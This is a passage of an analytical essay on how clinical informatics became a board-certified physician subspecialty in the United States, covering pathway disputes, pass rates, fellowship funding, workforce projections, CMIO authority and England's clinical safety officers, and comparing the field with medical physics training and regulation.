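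Hersh (2022), in *The Clinical Informatics Practice Pathway Should Be Maintained for Now*, replied that a fellowship-only rule would shut out mid-career physicians, few of whom can leave a job, and perhaps move their family, for two years on a fellow's salary. He also doubted that about 100 training positions could supply a country with roughly 6,000 hospitals, though he admitted that nobody knew how many informaticians it needed.

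Hersh agreed that the time had passed for certifying people with essentially no formal training, and proposed a third route. Trainees would study mostly online, do supervised projects in health care organisations, and spend several weeks at a time on site. They would pay tuition instead of receiving a salary. Hospice and palliative medicine had already tried something similar.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The directors' programmes competed with the practice pathway for applicants. Hersh taught AMIA's review course and ran an online master's degree that the pathway accepted, although he also helped direct a fellowship.

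The argument about the broken promise seems the hardest to answer. People who began a fellowship in 2020 had been told that the other route would close in 2022. They gave up two years of a specialist's pay, and the boards then kept offering the same certificate to people who had not. The pandemic and a shortage of informaticians don't remove that unfairness, though they may be good enough reasons to accept it.

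The board's pandemic argument is harder to assess. In paediatric hospital medicine, doctors could clearly lose their eligibility because of the pandemic. *COVID-19 and Its Potential Impact on Achieving Pediatric Hospital Medicine Board Certification* describes hospital doctors trained in both adult and child medicine who stopped building up paediatric experience when their employers moved them to adult wards, just before that field's practice pathway closed in 2024. ABPM did not explain in its announcement how the pandemic had interrupted informatics work, and if anything hospitals needed more of that work in 2020. The wish for larger numbers was probably the more important reason.

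The extension increased the number of certified informaticians. 840 people passed the exam in the three sittings from 2023 to 2025. Fellowships were producing fewer than 100 graduates a year, so several hundred of those who passed must have qualified through practice. The extension did much less to expand fellowships, which grew from 57 programmes to just over 60, after more than doubling during the first extension.

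### What the pass rates show

The directors' main evidence was the 2020 examination, in which 95% of fellowship-trained candidates passed. That figure came from an internal message board for programme directors. The overall pass rate was 84%, so Turer and colleagues calculated a rate of 82% for everyone else. About 36 of 38 fellows passed, compared with about 193 of the other 235 candidates.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If two more fellows had failed, their pass rate would have been 89%. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups like this one. The difference may well be real, but one year's results cannot establish its size.

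Even a real gap would not show that fellowship caused it. Fellows have chosen to spend two years on the subject, and a programme has selected them. Most are recently out of residency and used to taking examinations. Many practice-pathway candidates were studying around a full-time job, and some were probably taking the examination for a second or third time. Repeaters seem less likely to pass. In 2025, 59% of pathologists taking the informatics examination for the first time passed, compared with 50% of repeaters, according to the American Board of Pathology.

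The same figures also give the directors some support. Only 28 of the 49 pathologists who took the informatics examination in 2025 passed, or 57%, compared with 78% to 100% in every other subspecialty examination that pathologists took that year. Turer and colleagues say that fellowship is the rule in every other medical specialty. If so, the comparison is roughly between fields that require training and one that does not. But 49 people is a small group, and the final year probably attracted some who were badly prepared.

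Low pass rates also don't show that the certificate was losing value, because the people who failed did not get one. The 193 practice-pathway candidates who passed in 2020 had met the same standard as the 36 fellows. The directors' case therefore depends on skills the examination cannot measure, such as managing a difficult installation. They made this point themselves when they argued that supervised experience prepares a physician to practise. Their view is reasonable, but if it is right, a pass rate is poor evidence for it. Better evidence would compare how the two groups perform at work, and neither side offered that comparison.

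Employers cannot tell from the certificate which route its holder took. AMIA now tells them that certified informaticians may have qualified in different ways and are trained for the work "regardless of pathway". It also points them to a directory of people who have done fellowships.

### Emergency medicine and *Daniel*

The directors compared informatics with emergency medicine, which also certified its first generation on the basis of experience. Candidates there needed 7,000 hours of practising and teaching emergency medicine over at least five years, including 2,800 in a single 24-month period, and 50 hours of approved continuing education a year. The informatics pathway's 1,500 hours are less than a quarter of the 7,000. A fellowship falls in between, at about 3,200 hours, if a fellow works 40 hours a week and spends a fifth of the time in their own specialty.

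The comparison is a little unfair to informatics. Emergency doctors could build up hours quickly because hospitals already employed them full time to treat emergencies. Many physicians did informatics for only a day or two a week because that was all their hospital would pay for, so a requirement of 7,000 hours would have excluded many of the people the new subspecialty was meant to recognise.

Emergency medicine closed its practice track in 1988, less than a decade after issuing its first certificates, which led to a long legal dispute. Doctors who had worked in emergency departments without completing a residency in the field sued in 1990, in *Daniel v. American Board of Emergency Medicine*. They alleged that the board had conspired with an association of residency directors and a number of hospitals to keep certified doctors scarce and their pay high.

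In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, chiefly because the doctors lacked standing under antitrust law, which exists to protect competition. The court thought they wanted to share in the higher pay rather than to lower it. The judges therefore never decided whether closing the track had unlawfully restricted competition. The decision made it harder for excluded practitioners to challenge a closure under antitrust law, and left open whether patients or hospitals had paid more because of the closure.

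The people who lose most from a closure are those who were doing the job before training for it existed. In emergency medicine they could cite years of full-time work, whereas in informatics they are mostly physicians who started too late to complete 36 months of the work by June 2025, or who came to it in mid-career.

The boards have made fellowship easier in some ways, but these mainly help younger doctors and do little for a 50-year-old physician who has just taken charge of a hospital's records system. Pathologists can complete an informatics fellowship and a one-year pathology fellowship over the same two years. ABPM considers similar combinations case by case, and it allows surgical residents to train in informatics during their research years.

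The fellowships could not have started without the practice pathway. ACGME requires a certified informatician to direct each one, and at first the only certified informaticians had qualified through experience. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, all three certified members of the founding committee had qualified this way.

### The cost of a fellow

Lehmann and colleagues put the cost of an informatics fellow at $100,000 to $150,000 a year in 2018, including salary, benefits and a master's degree but not administrative support. By 2020 programme directors were quoting more than $150,000.

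Patel, Chaise and colleagues (2024), in *Structure and Funding of Clinical Informatics Fellowships*, surveyed 54 programme directors, 41 of whom replied. The average salary was $70,153 for fellows in their fourth year after medical school and $73,091 for those in their fifth. Programmes that paid for courses or degrees spent an average of $25,070 a year on them, though one spent $112,000. Most programmes also paid for conferences, laptops, training from software vendors and preparation for the examination. With benefits, part of the director's salary and an administrator's time added, a total of around $150,000 per fellow is plausible for a programme that includes a degree.

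Cardiology fellows also cost money, but they help to earn it back. A senior doctor with a fellow can see more patients, and the hospital bills for each one. Informatics has no billing codes, so an informatician who redesigns an alert cannot bill for the work, though it may prevent hundreds of dangerous prescriptions and shorten some hospital stays. Much of the saving goes to patients and insurers.

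Before clinical informatics became a recognised subspecialty, Safran (2009), in *Informatics Training for Clinicians Is More Important than Hardware and Software*, expected that recognition would let informatics programmes compete inside their hospitals for specialist training funds. Recognition did let them compete, but it created no new funds. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for much of American specialist training, but it caps the number of trainees it supports at each hospital, and most teaching hospitals have already reached their cap. At those hospitals, an informatics fellow has to take another trainee's funded place or be paid for from other sources.

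Programmes combined money from several sources. Hospitals or health systems and clinical departments each made up 28.3% of the funding sources that Patel and colleagues recorded for directors' salaries, and the offices that manage specialist training made up 13.2%. The rest included informatics departments, hospital IT, research grants and philanthropy. Programmes received little administrative support from outside their home departments, and 17 of the 41 received none.

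Fellows pay for part of their own training. In 26 of the 38 programmes that required clinical work, fellows could bill for the patients they saw in their original specialty. ACGME limits this work to a fifth of the week, and the income from it varies by specialty, so some fellows cover much less of their cost than others. Fellows also earn far less than they would as qualified specialists, a cost that programme budgets don't include.

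Money also affects what fellows learn. The Los Angeles programme depends entirely on its home department for funding, and Chamala and colleagues left out graduate courses at first because of the tuition. Their fellows learn instead from free online material and the hospital's own staff.

The 41 programmes were accredited for 210 fellows but employed 119, leaving 43% of places empty. Patel and colleagues mention the argument that the practice pathway took away potential applicants, but they also list other causes, including physicians who cannot afford two years on a fellow's salary and programmes that lack the money to fill their places. If the directors who wrote the open letter were right, more places should fill now that the pathway has closed, but if money is the main obstacle, the closure will mostly reduce the number of new informaticians.

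### How long would it take to reach 6,000?

When AMIA advertised its review course for the 2025 examination, it cited a "projected need" for 6,000 physicians trained in informatics. The number comes from Safran's 2004 call for a trained physician in every hospital. He made the call near the end of a national meeting, after learning he had only one minute to speak. Safran later wrote that counting medical practices instead of hospitals would have made the figure almost a hundred times larger.

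In its advertisement, AMIA put the number already certified at more than 2,500, but the true figure is higher. Patel and colleagues cite a count of 2,018 as of 2020, and another 1,605 people passed between October 2020 and October 2025. That makes about 3,600, which leaves a gap of 2,400.

The number of fellows now graduating each year is harder to establish. The 41 programmes in the survey had 62 first-year and 57 second-year fellows, or about 1.5 graduates per programme each year. At that rate, 60 programmes would produce 87. The American Medical Association lists 8 fellows completing training in the 2024 academic year at the 10 programmes based in family medicine and 17 at the 11 based in paediatrics, which together imply about 71 graduates a year from 60 programmes. A reasonable middle estimate is 80, of whom 76 would pass the examination at the fellows' 2020 rate.

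At 76 a year, closing a gap of 2,400 would take about 32 years. Candidates left over from the practice pathway will add some in 2026 and 2027, but even 300 would shorten this by only four years.

The 32-year figure also depends on nobody retiring. If certified informaticians work for an average of 30 years, about 120 of the present 3,600 would leave each year, more than the fellowships replace. The total would then fall until it settled at 30 times the yearly intake.

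| | New specialists a year | Years to reach 6,000 if nobody retires | Long-run total with 30-year careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fellowship output | 76 | 32 | about 2,300 |
| Every accredited place filled | 146 | 16 | about 4,400 |
| Intake needed to sustain 6,000 | 200 | 12 | 6,000 |

Filling every place would not be enough either. The second row assumes that all 60 programmes average about five places, as the surveyed programmes did across both years. That may be too high, since the newest programmes tend to be small.

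An intake of 200 fellows a year would mean about 420 in training at any time, costing roughly $63 million a year if each fellow costs $150,000 a year. In 2009, Safran proposed that 2% of every health IT budget should go to educating clinicians. He expected the government to spend $20 billion on electronic records, and 2% of that would have been $400 million, enough for about six years of training on that scale.

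The target of 6,000 informaticians, one per hospital, is doubtful. Hospitals in the same group often share a records system and the team that runs it. A small rural hospital may not need its own specialist, while a large teaching hospital may need several. The estimate of 80 new graduates a year is much better supported. At that rate, the number of certified informaticians will probably start to fall after 2027 unless someone pays for more fellows or the boards open another route to certification.

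## What authority did certification bring clinical informaticians?

By the end of 2025 about 3,600 American physicians had passed the clinical informatics examination. The certificate gave them a title that other doctors recognise, but not the authority to overrule a vendor or delay a software launch. That authority requires either a post whose holder makes such decisions or a law that requires a qualified person's approval. Most physicians in senior American informatics posts seem to have the certificate, but hospitals can appoint people without it, and it appears to have no legal function. England has no board certificate in informatics, but NHS standards require organisations to name a clinician who is responsible for the safety of their health software.

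### Where certified physicians work

The 2018 practice survey by Silverman and colleagues gives the best picture of ordinary certified physicians, despite its low response rate. Of the respondents, 38% worked for non-profit academic health systems, 23% for other non-profit health systems, 10% for federal systems and 8% for universities or health professional schools. They spent about a third of their informatics time on improving care, which includes building and maintaining decision support, and about a quarter on leadership.

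Internists and paediatricians made up just over half of the respondents. *Clinical informatics subspecialists* (2020), an analysis of everyone certified between 2013 and 2019, also found that most came from broad medical specialties and relatively few from procedural ones. A typical surgical department is therefore unlikely to have a certified member who can argue for what surgeons need from the software.

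Fellowship graduates often start in newly created jobs. Kim, Van Cain and Hron (2024), in *Job search strategies and early careers of clinical informatics fellowship alumni (2016-2022)*, surveyed 242 former fellows, of whom 101 replied. The median respondent spent half their time on informatics, and most earned at least as much as they would have in a purely clinical post. The 2022 graduates searched for a median of five months, and employers created positions for most of them.

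Many hospitals seem to have had no vacancy for a clinical informatician. A newly trained cardiologist can apply for a cardiologist's job, but an informatics graduate often has to persuade a hospital to create one. A job designed around one person may also disappear when that person leaves.

### The chief medical information officer

The best-known senior post is chief medical information officer (CMIO). *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist* describes the CMIO as a bridge between the medical staff and the hospital's technical needs, who may oversee the electronic health record and assign requests for informatics help. AMIA's *From Fellowship to Practice* lists CMIO and associate CMIO first among common jobs for fellowship graduates, but does not say how many graduates get them.

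WittKieffer's *Navigating Change & Growth* (2025) looks at the question from the other end, by asking people in senior posts about their qualifications. WittKieffer recruits hospital executives, and it ran the survey with AMDIS, an association for physicians who lead informatics. More than 160 American executives replied in April and May 2025, and just under half of them were CMIOs. Their qualifications were as follows:

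| | Board-certified | Not board-certified |
|---|---|---|
| Formal training in informatics | 41% | 9% |
| No formal training in informatics | 29% | 21% |

Of the respondents, 70% were certified, and 30% had reached a senior post without the certificate. The published question did not say which board it meant, but most respondents were probably thinking of informatics, since nearly all of them would presumably have said yes if they had counted certificates in internal medicine or surgery. Some may still have counted those certificates, so the true figure could be somewhat below 70%.

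These figures don't show that anyone got a post because of the certificate. On average the executives had spent 10.5 years in formal informatics roles, so a typical one started around the time of the first examination in 2013. Many probably had the job, or one like it, before they sat the exam, as the practice pathway allowed. The figures also don't show how often certified physicians reach these posts, because the 70% of respondents who were certified are only about 110 people, or 3% of everyone with the certificate.

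The posts carry less power than their titles suggest. Half of the CMIOs sat on their organisation's executive leadership team, and 92% of all respondents helped govern informatics projects and set priorities. But only 19% of CMIOs had a leadership budget of their own, and a third of those asked had no budget at all. Only 54% of respondents said they had the resources to do the job well, and 71% wanted more influence over strategy. One respondent described having "a significant impact on system strategy but minimal operational authority".

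CMIOs also increasingly report to the chief information officer, who runs hospital IT. The share who did so rose from 32% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, while the share reporting to the chief medical officer fell from 34% to 28%. WittKieffer takes this as a sign that clinical and technical work are becoming better integrated. It could also mean that IT is absorbing the job, which Abbott would have called subordination. A physician whose boss and budget are both in IT may find it harder to stop an IT project.

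### What employers and the law require

Hospitals evidently don't all require the certificate, since the uncertified 30% were appointed without it. On its page for employers, AMIA argues for hiring certified informaticians but mentions no rule requiring hospitals to do so. *AI in Health Care*, a letter published in July 2025, urges health systems to recruit certified informaticians and to list informatics as desirable experience when they advertise ordinary clinical jobs.

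Employers do insist on some other credentials. *Career Trajectories and Role Differentiation among Master's-Level Health Informatics Graduates* cites research in which about 41% of clinical informatics job advertisements required nursing credentials. Those advertisements cover many jobs that physicians would not apply for, but they show that employers will require a credential when they want the background it represents.

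The certificate also seems to have no legal function in the United States. The clearest sign is that people are still proposing to give it one. *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists* suggests that funders of digital health projects and hospital accreditors such as the Joint Commission should require qualified informaticians. According to *AI in Health Care*, experts at a November 2024 meeting of a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee wanted an informatician to review safety information about an AI model before a hospital started using it.

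### Are the systems any safer?

No study seems to show that hospitals with certified informaticians have safer or better systems. AMIA tells employers that certified informaticians improve quality, safety and patient outcomes, but its page offers no evidence. *AI in Health Care* cites no such study either, and relies on training requirements, the examination outline and surveys of what informaticians do.

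The intensive care article comes closest, by comparing countries. The United States contributes the most studies in which AI tools become part of intensive care work, which the article attributes to the maturity of American informatics. But according to the same article, the United States also holds most of the data used to train medical AI and publishes most of the research, and either could explain the difference.

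Certification may still do some good that nobody has measured. To detect it, a study would need an outcome that informaticians can plausibly change, and death rates depend on too many other things. A better study could count the alerts that fire wrongly or fail to fire, or measure how long a fault like the one with the nasal spray goes unnoticed. Testers could also enter dangerous prescriptions for fictional patients and record how many the software catches.

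A fair comparison would also have to account for hospital resources, since large teaching hospitals probably employ more certified informaticians but also have more money and more programmers. Researchers would need to measure the same hospitals before and after they hired a certified informatician, and track similar hospitals that hired none over the same period. To separate the effect of certification from that of experience, they would also need to compare certified and uncertified people who have done the same job for about as long.

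Such a study would need about 140 hospitals with a certified informatician in charge and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point advantage on the test with fictional patients. This assumes that hospitals' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. WittKieffer's survey reached only about 50 uncertified executives.

A cheaper study could compare the later careers of candidates who narrowly passed the examination with those of candidates who narrowly failed. The two groups know about as much, so any large difference would probably come from the certificate itself. That would show whether the title brings authority, but not whether it makes prescribing alerts more reliable.

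### Nurses, pharmacists and computer scientists

Nurses, pharmacists, dentists, computer scientists and doctors without a specialty certification cannot take the physicians' informatics examination, though many of them do the same work. *Perspectives on enhancing clinical informatics education in the artificial intelligence era* (Min, Jing and colleagues, 2024) counted 53 American universities with degree programmes in health or biomedical informatics. In one online master's class on decision support, 14 of the 33 students had a background in pharmacy and four in dentistry. The paper also found that educators had not agreed on what such courses should contain, so an employer can tell only roughly from the degree alone what its holder can do.

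AMIA had promised to return to the other professions after dealing with physicians, and it did so with the AMIA Health Informatics Certification, which was open to people from any of these backgrounds. Candidates generally needed practical experience and a degree in informatics or a related field, and they took a four-hour exam of 150 questions. The exam cost $996 for AMIA members and $1,322 for everyone else. Certificates lasted four years, and holders could renew them by earning 60 units of continuing education or passing the exam again.

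The first candidates took the health informatics examination between October 2021 and January 2022, according to AMIA. Fewer than 100 people qualified in the first group, according to UW–Madison's *Adjunct faculty Frank Liao among first cohort of health professionals to receive new health informatics certification*. The first physicians' examination had produced 455 certificates, although far fewer kinds of people could take it. In May 2023 the commission in charge added a route for people with a bachelor's degree and long experience, possibly to attract more applicants.

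AMIA has since decided to end the programme. Its board cites the programme's performance, sustainability and fit with AMIA's strategy, but gives no figures for applicants or costs. AMIA says it is exploring other forms of recognition but has not announced a replacement. Under the old rules, anyone who failed to renew the certificate lost the right to use the title. People who earned it now keep it permanently, with no requirement to keep up with the field.

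The programme probably failed for lack of demand. It had a published outline of topics and an examination, but no employer had to hire the people who passed. Employers don't have to hire certified physicians either, but they already knew what an ABMS certificate meant. An AMIA committee ran the new certificate and had to build its reputation from nothing. Nurses already had their own informatics certificate, and pharmacists had a licence that hospitals required, so many in both groups may have seen little reason to pay $1,000 for another title.

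Non-physicians can still reach senior posts. AMIA (2026) announced Philip Payne as its new president. Payne, who is also chief health AI officer of BJC Health and WashU Medicine, has a PhD and is not a physician, so he could not sit the physicians' certification examination.

### England's clinical safety officers

Britain offers postgraduate courses in informatics but has no national board certificate for physicians. Informatics is also a small part of doctors' specialist training there, according to a British study cited in *Clinical Informatics Education to Advance Learning Health Systems*. England instead has a role set out in law.

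The NHS in England has two standards for managing the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that put it into use. Both have legal backing under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and require the organisation to name a clinical safety officer.

The clinical safety officer must be a suitably experienced clinician with current professional registration, and must understand how to manage risk in clinical settings. The job is therefore open to nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. The NHS runs training courses for these officers, but the standards don't require anything like the American board examination.

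The team first lists the ways the software could harm a patient. For the heart patients who used timolol eye drops, the hazard would be that the system counts the drops as a beta-blocker and so fails to show a reminder. The team estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, decides what to do about it, and records all of this in a hazard log. It then writes a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The clinical safety officer reviews and approves these documents before the system goes live, and the team must revisit them when the software changes.

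The organisation needs the officer's approval to comply with the standards, which gives the officer authority that an American certificate doesn't. But the officer usually works for the company or hospital whose software is under review, and may face pressure to approve it on time. Many organisations also appear not to follow the standards. In 2025, researchers who had sent freedom of information requests to NHS organisations in England reported that most of the digital tools in use lacked full assurance under the two standards.

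England requires a responsible person but tests that person lightly, while the United States tests its informaticians thoroughly but lets hospitals decide whether to listen to them. No study seems to have compared the results, so it isn't clear which arrangement protects patients better.

### Who oversees medical AI?

Hospitals are now giving informatics leaders responsibility for AI, whether or not they trained for it. In WittKieffer's survey, 77% of respondents named AI projects as a top priority for their department, and 29% of chief medical information officers had primary responsibility for their organisation's AI work. Most were buying tools from vendors, and only 34% had any part in building AI tools. Many also said their duties had grown without extra money or staff.

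It is fairly clear that somebody needs to check these tools. According to the intensive care article, fewer than 10% of the FDA's approvals of medical AI included a prospective study of how the product performed after it went on sale. The article gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and raises too many alarms for patients with chronic kidney disease. An informatician on the unit could notice the pattern, recalibrate the model and adjust its alerts before the staff began ignoring them.

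*AI in Health Care* argues that certified informaticians are already well prepared for this work. They understand the codes and databases that supply the models, and they know how to fit software into a ward's routine. Their examination also covers AI, and the letter cites a survey in which 37% of fellows had built AI tools during their training. It recommends a funded role for them that starts at one or two days a week and reports to senior executives.

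The intensive care article, published in January 2026, disagrees about the preparation. It calls for more certified informaticians, but says that most training programmes and certificates predate the widespread use of AI and do not meet today's needs. It recommends online courses and partnerships with more experienced hospitals. *People, process, technology*, a guide to choosing a fellowship, reports a similar complaint from some alumni, who felt well trained in areas such as hospital operations but underprepared in AI, cybersecurity and data science.

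The evidence mostly supports the second view. Only 37% of fellows built AI tools, and most certified informaticians never did a fellowship. Artificial intelligence and machine learning make up only about 1% of the examination's marks, if every topic in their domain counts equally. The current examination outline is based on a practice survey from 2018. About three-quarters of certified informaticians had passed the examination by October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

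Still, much of what a hospital needs its AI overseer to know is not about AI. The sepsis example calls for someone who understands kidney disease, the alert settings and the nurses' habits, and informaticians learn these things. They seem better placed to find out that a tool is failing on a particular ward than to judge how a language model might fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

Clinical informaticians also have competitors for the work. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) drew on discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators. It found that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks of clinical AI, and that often nobody is clearly accountable for a given tool. Patients usually can't see that a tool is in use, so they don't report its mistakes.

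Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, with a separate team overseeing both. They define these jobs by what the person knows about the tool and the ward, without reference to certification. A certified informatician could fill any of them, but so could a nurse, a data scientist or someone from IT, and some health systems already choose IT staff as technology owners.

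## How did law and evidence establish other hybrid professions?

American hospitals can choose whether to employ a certified clinical informatician. They have much less choice about medical physicists and infection preventionists, because regulators and accreditors require them. EU law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These occupations became mandatory in different ways. Medical physicists had an examination decades before Congress required their services. Infection control became a condition of hospital accreditation before it had an examination or strong evidence that it worked. Data protection officers have a legally protected post but don't have to pass an examination.

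### Physicists certified by a medical board

A medical physicist in a cancer centre measures the radiation a radiotherapy machine delivers and helps plan treatments so that the prescribed dose reaches the right part of the body. A badly calibrated machine gives every patient the wrong dose, and neither the patients nor their doctors can see the mistake. *Medical physics workforce in the United States* (Newhauser, Gress and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of American medical physicists at about 8,200. Roughly three-quarters specialise in radiotherapy, and most of the others look after imaging equipment such as CT scanners.

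In the 1920s there were no courses in medical physics, and most physicists in the field learned the work in radiotherapy centres. The Radiological Society of North America started certifying them in 1934, according to *Focus on MP*, a column published by the American Board of Radiology (ABR). Radiologists and physicists then wanted the ABR, which already certified radiologists, to take over certifying physicists. The Second World War delayed the transfer until 1947, when the board certified its first 20 physicists, according to the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The board held its first formal physics examinations in 1949. Podgorsak, Stickel and colleagues (2026) report in *Focus on MP* that well over 10,000 physicists have now gained the certificate or are working towards it.

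Of the 24 boards in the American Board of Medical Specialties, only the American Board of Radiology and the genetics board certify people who are not physicians. Radiologists probably gave up very little by admitting physicists, because they needed accurate measurements and did not want to make them. The arrangement resembles Abbott's division of labour, although the physicists' certificate comes from a board that radiologists founded. Physicists do have power on that board, and one of them, Matthew Podgorsak, chairs its trustees in 2026. Clinical informatics has not admitted pharmacists and computer scientists in the same way.

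### How residencies became compulsory

Until 2014 a physicist could qualify for the board's examination without a formal residency, much as informaticians later did through the practice pathway. Pressure for change came from within the profession, as radiotherapy became more complicated and clinics wanted more physicists. Reports that only 53% of candidates passed the oral part of the examination also raised doubts about how well clinics were training them. *Navigating the medical physics education and training landscape* (Loughery, Starkschall and colleagues, 2017) traces the proposed remedy, compulsory accredited training, to a debate published in 2000, when the field had only seven accredited graduate programmes and four accredited residencies.

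AAPM's board adopted the idea as policy, and in October 2007 the ABR agreed. Anyone who first took Part 1 of the examination in 2014 or later would have to complete an accredited residency before taking Part 2. A residency normally lasts two years and follows a master's degree or doctorate. The ABR gave more than six years' notice and kept to the 2014 date, unlike the boards that twice extended the informatics practice pathway.

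The obvious danger was a shortage of physicists. *AAPM Report 373* counts fewer than 20 accredited residencies in 2007. A few years later, *Management of an affiliated physics residency program using a commercial software tool* estimated that American radiotherapy residencies were producing about 25 graduates a year, when the country would soon need 125 to 200. By February 2013, residencies offered about 84 new places a year. *Medical Physics Residency Consortium* (Parker, Duhon and colleagues, 2014) projected a need for 180 and calculated that creating enough places would take about seven more years.

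Residencies then grew quickly, but so did the degree programmes that feed them. The figures below come from Loughery and colleagues.

| Year | New residents | Graduates of accredited degree and certificate programmes | Share of those graduates who entered a residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 60 | 210 | 14% |
| 2011 | 70 | 215 | 29% |
| 2013 | 120 | 288 | 28% |
| 2015 | 134 | 332 | 36% |
| 2016 | 144 | 258 | 39% |

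Many graduates go into research or industry and never want a residency. Loughery and colleagues estimate that about 60% intend to work in clinics, which would be about 200 of the 2015 graduates, but only 120 found a residency. Graduates with doctorates were more likely to find one than those with master's degrees, and the median degree programme placed only 22% of its graduates. About a third of surveyed residency applicants said that knowing the odds earlier would have changed their decision to study medical physics.

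Medical physics still has too few residencies for its applicants. National Matching Services' *Summary Results of the 2026 MedPhys Match* (2026) records 343 applicants who ranked programmes and only 199 places. The match placed 195 applicants and left 148 without a residency. Applicants sent an average of 25 applications each. In clinical informatics fellowships, by contrast, many places are empty. Would-be physicists compete for residencies because they can't otherwise get the certificate that many jobs require. Informatics fellows also give up a specialist's salary, which most physics graduates have never had.

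### Who paid for the residencies

Physics residencies expanded faster than informatics fellowships partly because residents do work that a clinic would otherwise have to pay for. Parker and colleagues describe a residency at Mary Bird Perkins Cancer Center in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, which paid its residents the same as junior doctors. The centre could employ three or four residents for the cost of one certified physicist. Parker and colleagues estimated that a first-year resident does a quarter of a physicist's work and a second-year resident does half, so the centre got about as much work for its money from residents as from a certified physicist.

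Supervision was the tighter limit. AAPM recommends two physicists for each resident, so the centre's 12 physicists could train six residents at a time, or three new ones a year. The nearby university produced about six graduates a year. The centre therefore formed a consortium with three other institutions, all within a four-hour drive. The centre handled the accreditation paperwork, and each partner paid and trained its own residents. Examiners from several sites tested every resident by video every four months, which kept the standard similar across the group.

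Professional societies also contributed. AAPM approved $560,000 for new imaging residencies in 2012, and the Radiological Society of North America matched it, according to *AAPM/SNMMI Joint Task Force*. Some universities instead moved the cost to students by creating a professional doctorate that includes the clinical training. Vanderbilt University started the first in 2009.

Students carry much of the risk under this system. A two-year master's degree can cost $43,000 to more than $135,000, and students pay for it before they know whether they will get a residency.

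### Did the requirement cause a shortage?

Newhauser and colleagues judged the workforce to be about the right size in 2023 but named residency places as the main limit on the supply of new physicists. Based on 2012 figures, about 2.2% of physicists retired each year, or roughly 180 out of 8,200. The 195 people who matched to residencies in 2026, plus those who found a place outside the match, would be only slightly more than enough to replace that many retirees, and the retirement rate has been rising.

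Imaging physicists look most at risk of a shortage. *AAPM DWWSS report 449* (Steiner, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2020 survey in which the median age was 55 and 35% of respondents planned to retire within about five years, but it has no follow-up data on how many did. The American College of Radiology's *Appendix 5* warns that compulsory accredited training may lead to a long-term shortage, and that programmes with limited places tend to prefer people with doctorates.

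Rural clinics already seem to be struggling to hire. *Underserved communities in the radiation therapy land of plenty* describes posts that took two years to fill, though its evidence is mostly an online discussion and one physicist's experience of temporary jobs.

Retirements would have caused some of the shortage anyway. But under the old rules, some of the 148 people who failed to match could have taken junior jobs and qualified through experience, so the residency requirement almost certainly lowers the number of new certified physicists each year. In Baghwala, Goss and Jordan (2026), *Six months of clinical experience should be a prerequisite*, residency director Matthew Goss blames both the shortage and rising salaries on the difficulty of getting a residency. Critics of occupational closure would predict higher pay, which gives physicists who are already certified a reason to be content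 with the bottleneck.

It is less clear how the public benefited. In the same debate, Arjit Baghwala reports that an average of 65% of first-time candidates passed the oral examination over the past eight years. That is better than the 53% that worried the profession, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of candidates, and more than 95% of radiation oncologists pass theirs. A pass rate is also weak evidence of whether patients get the right dose. Comparing errors at clinics with residency-trained and experience-trained physicists would be far more informative, and it seems feasible because physicists already check each other's measurements of radiotherapy machines.

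### US radiation and mammography rules

The ABR can't require anyone to hire the physicists it certifies, but the government can require hospitals to use a qualified physicist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states that act for it license hospitals to use radioactive material. Some treatments, such as those that move a strong radioactive source into the body by remote control, need an "authorized medical physicist" whose name appears on a licence or permit. Under the NRC's *Training for an authorized medical physicist*, a physicist can qualify with a certificate from a board the NRC recognises, or with a master's degree or doctorate, a year of full-time training and a year of supervised work.

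The boards and the regulator have sometimes disagreed about what a certificate should cover. Only one board, in nuclear cardiology, met the conditions that the NRC's 2002 rule set for work experience and a supervisor's written statement, and it had designed its programme around the rule. NRC's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* (2005) therefore revised the conditions, and the regulator recognised the ABR's certificates from 2007.

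The ABR gave up that recognition at the end of 2023. Tien, Simiele and colleagues (2025) explain in *The implications of the American Board of Radiology's decision* that newly certified physicists must now document their training and experience, and a supervisor must attest that they can carry out radiation safety duties on their own. Until they meet these requirements, they can hold the profession's highest certificate and still lack permission for part of the job. The attestation doesn't cover clinical skill. The regulations require a year of training and a year of work experience, but it is unclear whether a residency counts as one, the other or some of each. Of 55 residency directors who answered a 2021 survey, 57% gave the attestation to their graduating residents and 43% did not.

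Mammography law is more specific. Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in October 1992. After 1 October 1994, according to the FDA, almost every facility needed accreditation and a government certificate to offer mammograms legally. The Act also requires a qualified medical physicist to survey each facility every year, as the FDA set out in a 1997 rule. The current definition of "qualified" is in eCFR's *Quality standards*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. A physicist needs:

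- a state licence or approval, or a certificate from a body the FDA accepts
- at least a master's degree in a physical science, with 20 semester hours of physics
- 20 hours of training in surveying mammography facilities
- experience of surveying at least one facility and ten machines, under supervision

To stay qualified, the physicist has to survey at least two facilities and six machines every two years and keep up continuing education. Until April 1999, people already doing the job could qualify with a bachelor's degree and half the physics normally required, provided they had twice the specialised training and had surveyed twice as many machines.

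This rule does not require a residency or the ABR's certificate, but state law can be stricter. Newhauser and colleagues found that the ABR certificate is enough to get a licence in every state that regulates medical physicists, and that in some places it is the only qualification accepted. Even so, more than a third of imaging physicists were not board-certified in 2019.

### Infection prevention before SENIC

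An infection preventionist works out which patients have caught infections in hospital, looks for the cause and persuades staff to change what they do. The job combines epidemiology with nursing, microbiology or medicine, and most who do it started as nurses.

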